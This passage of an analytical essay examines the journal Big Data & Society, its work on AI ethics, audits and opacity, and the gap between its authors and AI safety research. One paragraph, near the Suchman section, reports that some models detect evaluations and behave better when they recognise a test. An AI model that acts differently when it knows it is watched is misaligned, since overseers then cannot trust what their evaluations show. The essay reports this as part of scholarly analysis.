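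Laufer and colleagues found that machine learning and quantitative work on fairness took up an outsized share of the FAccT conference, at the expense of AI policy and governance. This suggests that the journal's usual subjects were not central there. They also concluded that FAccT had exposed its community to ideas from other disciplines, so social science could still have influenced it. But that conclusion rests on a survey that only 60 of 918 people answered. Of these, 44 reported expertise in science or engineering and 23 in the humanities, social sciences or arts, with some reporting both.

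### Audits and practical guidance

Some work on AI ethics is more practical and gives organisations guidance on what to do. Shea Brown, Jovana Davidovic and Ali Hasan published "The algorithm audit" in the journal in 2021. They thought existing proposals were either too general to apply or too narrowly concerned with technical measures of fairness and transparency. In their audit, the auditor first lists the interests of everyone the algorithm affects, then assesses the algorithm on a set of measures and records in a table how much each measure matters to each interest.

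For a hiring algorithm, the interests might include the applicant's in contesting a rejection and the employer's in finding good staff. The measures might include how well its decisions can be explained and how its error rates differ between groups. Poor explanations would count heavily against the system because applicants need them to contest a rejection, even if the employer did not mind. The method makes these judgements visible, but two auditors could still weigh the same interests differently.

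David Leslie's *Understanding artificial intelligence ethics and safety* (2019), a guide for the public sector from the Alan Turing Institute in London, is an early example of practical advice that draws on the journal's work, among other research. Leslie organises the advice around fairness, accountability, sustainability and transparency, and explains how a project team should apply them. The guide covers some of the same topics as Burrell's work on opacity and the map of ethical concerns by Mittelstadt and colleagues.

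The guide is better evidence of influence than a citation in another academic article, because its readers were people building and buying systems. But Leslie also drew on law, philosophy and computer science, and other authors had made similar points about bias and transparency. It is hard to say what the advice would have lacked without the journal, or whether any public body acted differently because of it.

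### The turn to AI

The journal has since moved further into AI. Its first issue of 2025 included articles on AI regulation in Chile and the origins of synthetic data, alongside others on ageing and online shopping (dblp, *Big Data & Society, Volume 12*, 2025). Later that year, in *Cross-Cultural Challenges in Generative AI*, Vicsek, Zajko and colleagues (2025) described how AI systems adapted to local values could conflict with universal human rights, for example in a society where homophobia is common.

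In October 2025 the journal published a special theme on controversies about AI, edited by Anna Jobin, Noortje Marres, Christian Katzenbach and Anders Kristian Munk. Human-IST's *New publication and special issue on the controversiality of AI* (2025) reports that the contributors ask what makes AI controversial and what these disputes do for society and democracy. The theme treats public disagreement as a subject of study, not just as an obstacle to adopting the technology.

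Two of the editors wrote further on the subject in a 2026 article in another journal, *AI & Society*. According to a summary from HIIG, an internet research institute in Berlin, they distinguish two kinds of dispute. Some involve organised communities with a specific stake in how an organisation uses AI, and these have particular potential for democratic control. Broader controversies involve the general public and spread concern across many areas of life, which makes it harder to hold anyone to account.

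Other recent articles examine who controls the infrastructure behind AI. *Exploring Digital Platforms in Agriculture*, by Sauvagerd, Mayer and Hartmann (2025), summarises their article on farming. In many industries new digital companies have displaced established ones, but in agriculture large suppliers such as John Deere and Bayer have formed partnerships with Microsoft, Amazon and Google. The suppliers run platforms that combine data from weather services, satellites and farm machines, and the technology companies provide the AI and cloud computing.

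Agricultural platforms turn a farm's activities into data, and their operators decide what to share and with whom, then make money from the analysis. Sauvagerd and colleagues mapped the sector's business relationships and found that it relies on a few technology companies for its digital infrastructure. They argue that this could marginalise start-ups and reduce farmers' autonomy. The map is better evidence of the dependence than of the effect on farmers, because a partnership between two companies does not show what happens on a farm.

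The timing suggests that the journal may only have recorded a shift already under way. *Emergence and Evolution of 'Big Data' Research* (2025) analysed 70,163 articles from 1993 to 2022 and found that authors' keywords across the field had converged on machine learning, deep learning, AI and cloud computing. The journal's authors were moving in the same direction as this much larger literature and could hardly have caused the shift.

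The objection is weaker for the questions researchers asked about AI. Machine learning could have spread without anyone studying the unseen labour behind a dataset or the companies behind a farming platform, and the journal gave these topics regular space and expert review. The journal may have mattered most in its early years. Few social scientists worked on big data before its launch, so many later contributors were probably new to the subject, and a dedicated journal gave them a reason to take it up. By the 2020s, authors such as Denton and Katzenbach had plenty of other places to publish.

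## How far is the journal from AI safety research, and why?

AI safety research tries to prevent severe harm from advanced AI, including harm from systems that pursue unintended goals or escape human control. It has little visible connection with *Big Data & Society*, though direct evidence about the journal is limited. The best numbers measure the divide between AI safety and AI ethics, which are both much larger than the journal.

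### The divide between safety and ethics

Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, mapped who writes papers with whom. They began with 102,329 papers from twelve conferences held between 2020 and 2025, including FAccT and the main machine learning meetings. They searched these for 114 safety keywords, such as "reward hacking", and 102 ethics keywords, such as "algorithmic bias". The keywords also matched many irrelevant papers, so a language model checked the matches, which left 6,442.

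Roytburg and Miller classified a paper as safety if all its keywords came from the safety list, as ethics if they all came from the ethics list, and otherwise as mixed. They classified each author in the same way, based on all of that author's papers. Only 9.5 percent of the papers were mixed, but 51 percent of the 4,564 authors with at least two papers were.

The main measure is homophily, the tendency of people to associate with others like themselves. Here it means the share of co-author links that join two people from the same field, which was 83.1 percent. In a second network, which links papers that have an author in common, homophily was 71.2 percent.

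The 83.1 percent figure probably leaves out the mixed authors, because it exactly matches the separate rates Roytburg and Miller give for safety authors (73.5 percent) and ethics authors (68.2 percent) if every author belongs to one of just two groups. In that case, of every 100 links, about 47 joined two safety authors, 36 joined two ethics authors and 17 crossed between the fields. If the same authors had chosen partners without regard to field, only about half the links would have been within a single field.

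The divide exists among authors who clearly belong to one field, but half of the regular authors don't. Some of that half may seem mixed only because the safety list includes general words such as "testing" and "validation".

The study's other prominent finding is weaker. According to the abstract, 5 percent of papers carry more than 85 percent of the connections between the fields. In the results table, which covers authors instead of papers, 88.1 percent of the shortest co-author chains between a safety author and an ethics author run through the best-connected 5 percent. But when Roytburg and Miller shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random, the figure was still 86.4 percent. Most of the concentration therefore has little to do with safety and ethics and comes from a few authors having very many collaborators, as in most research networks.

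They also counted how many pairs of authors a chain of a given length could connect.

| Pair of authors | Connected within 3 steps | Within 5 steps | Within 7 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety and safety | 4.1% | 23.6% | 40.0% |
| Ethics and ethics | 2.3% | 15.0% | 29.5% |
| Safety and ethics | 1.8% | 16.9% | 33.8% |

Of the pairs made up of one safety author and one ethics author, 16.9 percent were within five steps of each other. With random labels, the figure would have been 21.5 percent, which indicates some separation. But pairs of ethics authors were even less likely to be within five steps, so part of the apparent gap between the two communities comes from how scattered the ethics community is.

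None of this is direct evidence about *Big Data & Society*, because the study covers no journals. Sociologists who publish only in journals are missing from the data. Roytburg and Miller also chose to measure co-authorship because they consider citations a noisy sign of engagement. A safety researcher could read and cite the journal for years without writing a paper with one of its authors.

### Direct evidence about the journal

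A more direct test is whether major safety publications cite the journal. A suitable one to check is the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), which summarises for governments the research on risks from general-purpose AI. It has 1,451 references, according to a think tank's summary with the same title, BISI's *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026).

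The first 487 of these references, about a third, include one article from *Big Data & Society* and six papers from FAccT. This count leaves out the other 964, so the journal's total could be higher. The references are listed in the order the report cites them, and the first third mostly concerns how companies build AI, what it can do, and its misuse for fakes, persuasion and cyberattacks. The rest of the report may cite social science more often or less often.

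The one article is *A Typology of Artificial Intelligence Data Work* (2024), by James Muldoon and three colleagues, on the human labour behind AI systems. The references around it are about computing power and the filtering of training data, so the report probably cites the article to describe how companies build AI, not as evidence of a danger.

One reference in 487 is very few, but a large share of the list is preprints and company documents, so any social science journal would be rare in it. Individual researchers appear there more easily than the journal does. Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi, who co-wrote the journal's third most-cited article, are both in this part of the list for other work, though that article is not. Mittelstadt co-wrote one of the FAccT papers, on deepfakes, and Floridi wrote about AI's power to persuade.

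Two general web searches for articles in the journal on AI safety, alignment, existential risk (the risk of human extinction or a similarly permanent catastrophe) or longtermism returned none. Neither was a search of the journal's own archive, so it may still have published some. AI safety would fit the journal's 2025 special theme on AI controversies, but none of the ten titles that Human-IST lists for the theme mentions it or existential risk. The closest is Tommy Shaffer Shane's article on AI incidents. Titles are a crude guide, and an article such as "AI as super-controversy" could discuss existential risk at length.

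Scholars with similar interests have written critically about AI safety in other journals. Jenna Burrell, who wrote the journal's article on opacity, and Jacob Metcalf introduced a special issue of *First Monday* on AI and power. Hendrix (2024) writes in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power* that the issue's papers examine the "epistemic culture" of AI safety, meaning how people in the field decide what counts as knowledge. In the *International Journal of Communication*, Asher Kessler criticised longtermism, the view that protecting the distant future is a moral priority, as an ideology that underlies Big Tech. AI safety falls within critical data studies, even if it has rarely or never been the focus of an article in *Big Data & Society*.

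Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, distinguish four ways of handling the tensions between AI safety and AI ethics: radical confrontation, disengagement, compartmentalised coexistence and critical bridging. On this limited evidence, the journal is closest to disengagement, because it doesn't appear to have campaigned against safety research or tried to combine that research with its own concerns.

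### Objects, methods, venues and money

The most basic reason for the distance is that the journal's authors mostly study institutions and power, whereas safety researchers are more likely to study how a model behaves, such as whether it pursues a goal its developers did not intend. If an algorithm wrongly cut off a family's welfare payments, the journal's authors would ask who commissioned it, which records it used and whether the family could appeal. According to Roytburg and Miller, safety research often traces a failure to a badly specified objective, while ethics research traces it to social and technical systems that reproduce old inequalities.

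The two fields therefore use different methods. Safety researchers run experiments on models, including red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke harmful behaviour. Articles in the journal more often use interviews, documents, histories and conceptual argument. Neither group is well placed to judge the other's evidence. Researchers cannot learn what a model would do under attack by interviewing a welfare officer, or why a government bought the model by red-teaming it.

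Publishing in different venues reinforces the separation. Safety researchers publish at computer science conferences, as preprints or through AI companies, often within weeks. *Big Data & Society* publishes long, peer-reviewed articles for a mainly social science readership. Burrell and Metcalf argue that a small group of industrialists limits what researchers can say about the industry's power in mainstream computer science publications, which would push critics towards social science journals.

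This explanation is incomplete, since some of this criticism appears at computing conferences. In *What is Safety?*, De, Lima and Zou (2026) studied how leading generative AI companies use the word "safety" in public documents, and how this language establishes the companies' authority and responsibility. The subject and method would have suited *Big Data & Society*, but the paper appeared at CHI, the main conference on human-computer interaction.

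Money is another cause. AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long-term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) cites $336 million in AI safety funding from Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker with close ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to find out how to do the most good with limited resources. Funding on this scale lets researchers build careers in AI safety without the approval of social science departments or journals. AlgorithmWatch, which campaigns on the present effects of algorithms, is a party to the dispute, though it says it takes long-term risks seriously and objects only to making artificial general intelligence the sole focus. There is no comparable total for critical data studies, so the size of the funding gap is unknown.

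### Is AI a single thing?

The journal has published one argument that bears directly on how safety researchers talk. In *The uncontroversial 'thingness' of AI*, Lucy Suchman of Lancaster University (2023) asks why people who disagree about almost everything about AI still agree that it is a thing. She uses the term "AI" for a set of currently dominant techniques that extract statistical correlations from large datasets and adjust their parameters in response to feedback. In a passage that the education writer Stephen Downes quotes, she attributes the apparent unity of AI to a "strategic vagueness" that benefits its promoters. Journalists, officials and the public are unsure what the word refers to, and assume that someone else knows.

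Suchman argues that controversy can make the problem worse. Warnings that AI may destroy humanity and promises that it will cure cancer both present AI as one powerful agent, and this picture attracts more investment. Her criticism also applies to many of the journal's own authors, who write about "AI" and its harms in the same general way.

A safety researcher could reply that much of the field's work does not need such a picture, because it concerns particular systems whose dangerous behaviour can be measured. According to AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026), some models can detect when they are being evaluated and change their behaviour in response. Neel Nanda (2025), in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, discusses an example from Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which often identified the tests as tests. When researchers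 suppressed the internal activity associated with that recognition, the model misbehaved more often, which suggests that its good results had partly depended on recognising the tests.

The result doesn't depend on the word "AI", so Suchman's argument is stronger against general claims, such as forecasts of what "AI" will do to humanity, than against tests of a named model. But she also asks who benefits from the general claims, and the tests don't show that. AI companies also currently make many of the decisions about which behaviours to test for and how much misbehaviour is acceptable.

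### The distraction dispute

The best-known complaint against AI safety is that talk of existential risk distracts people from harm that is already happening. Nancy Jecker and co-authors (2024) argued in the *Journal of Medical Ethics* that existential risk grabs headlines and diverts attention from more immediate threats. Roytburg and Miller describe a version about resources, which holds that talent, money and attention are limited, so if society deals with speculative risks first, people who suffer from discriminatory systems today must wait.

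*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested the claim about attention in three online experiments with over 10,000 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read headlines about AI as a catastrophic threat, while others read about present problems such as discrimination and disinformation, or about AI's benefits. The catastrophic headlines made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about present harms, which remained the greater concern.

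Some people who worry about existential risk thought this result refuted their critics. In *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes*, Mowshowitz (2025) concluded that the distraction claim "simply is not true". He found the result more credible because Hoes had called the long-term risks "sci-fi doom", so any bias she had would have favoured the critics.

The experiments are good evidence against a direct trade-off in people's minds, but weaker evidence about institutions. A person can worry about both extinction and biased hiring, but a foundation cannot spend the same dollar on both, and a parliamentary committee has limited time. Testing for a trade-off in institutions would require records of grants, legislation and news coverage over several years.

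Warnings of extinction may also not be very good at capturing attention. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (*From Catastrophic to Concrete*, 2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and argue that concern about AI rises more when messages describe nearby harms, such as lost jobs and damage to relationships or mental health. They say that campaigns about existential risk have not produced lasting public mobilisation.

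AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* argues that AI's promoters and those who warn of existential risk both support a vision of AI with supreme capabilities. This is close to Suchman's point. Survey experiments cannot test this accusation, which could be true even if nobody's concern about present harm had fallen.

Safety researchers, for their part, complain that structural critique often ends in recommendations that an engineer cannot carry out. Roytburg and Miller call this the scoping argument. A call for "justice" or "inclusivity", for example, does not specify which data to remove or which error rate to reduce.

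The complaint fits some of the journal's work better than the rest. Kitchin's broad concept of the data assemblage gives an engineer little to build, but Veale and Binns's proposal for a third party to hold sensitive data is specific enough to put into practice. The complaint also depends on the assumption that the remedy should be a change to the model. If the problem is that a welfare office has no appeals process, the office can create one without changing the code.

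### Opacity and interpretability

Opacity is the clearest case of a problem that both groups study. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability study one of the three forms that Burrell described, the one that comes from machine learning itself. They examine a neural network's internal activity to try to work out how it produces its outputs. Much of this research takes place at AI companies or at organizations close to them. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) has authors from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Apollo Research and several universities.

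Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, has described the team's recent shift towards more practical work on tasks that bear on safety and that researchers can test on current models.

Burrell's warning that explanations of a spam filter can be incomplete also applies to this research. A short description of a language model's internal activity may be easy to read but leave out what determined the model's output.

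But the two groups want explanations for different people. Suppose a bank uses a language model to assess loan applications and it rejects one. An interpretability researcher at the company that built the model might find that the model had inferred the applicant's ethnicity from her address and that its stated reasons omitted this. The company could then retrain the model or set up a monitor to catch similar cases.

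The applicant would learn nothing from this research unless somebody told her. She needs a reason for the decision that she can understand and a way to challenge it, and the research alone provides neither. It could even replace one of Burrell's forms of opacity with another, because the company would now understand a decision that nobody understood before, and might keep the explanation secret. The remaining obstacle would be legal and political, the kind studied in the journal.

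The approaches could also support each other. Roytburg and Miller suggest using interpretability tools in the deep audits that ethics researchers have called for. In the loan case, a regulator could require the company to give an independent auditor access to the tools. The auditor could then check whether the bank's explanation to the applicant matched what happened inside the model.

It is unknown whether the two literatures cite each other. Burrell's article does not appear among the first 487 references of the International AI Safety Report, but that list covers far more than interpretability. Roytburg and Miller did not measure citations, so their data cannot answer the question either. Their keywords also separate work on this problem partly by vocabulary, with "interpretability", "explainability" and "black-box models" on the safety list and "transparency" on the ethics list. Two papers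 about the same loan model could therefore be classified differently, one as safety and the other as ethics, because they use different words.
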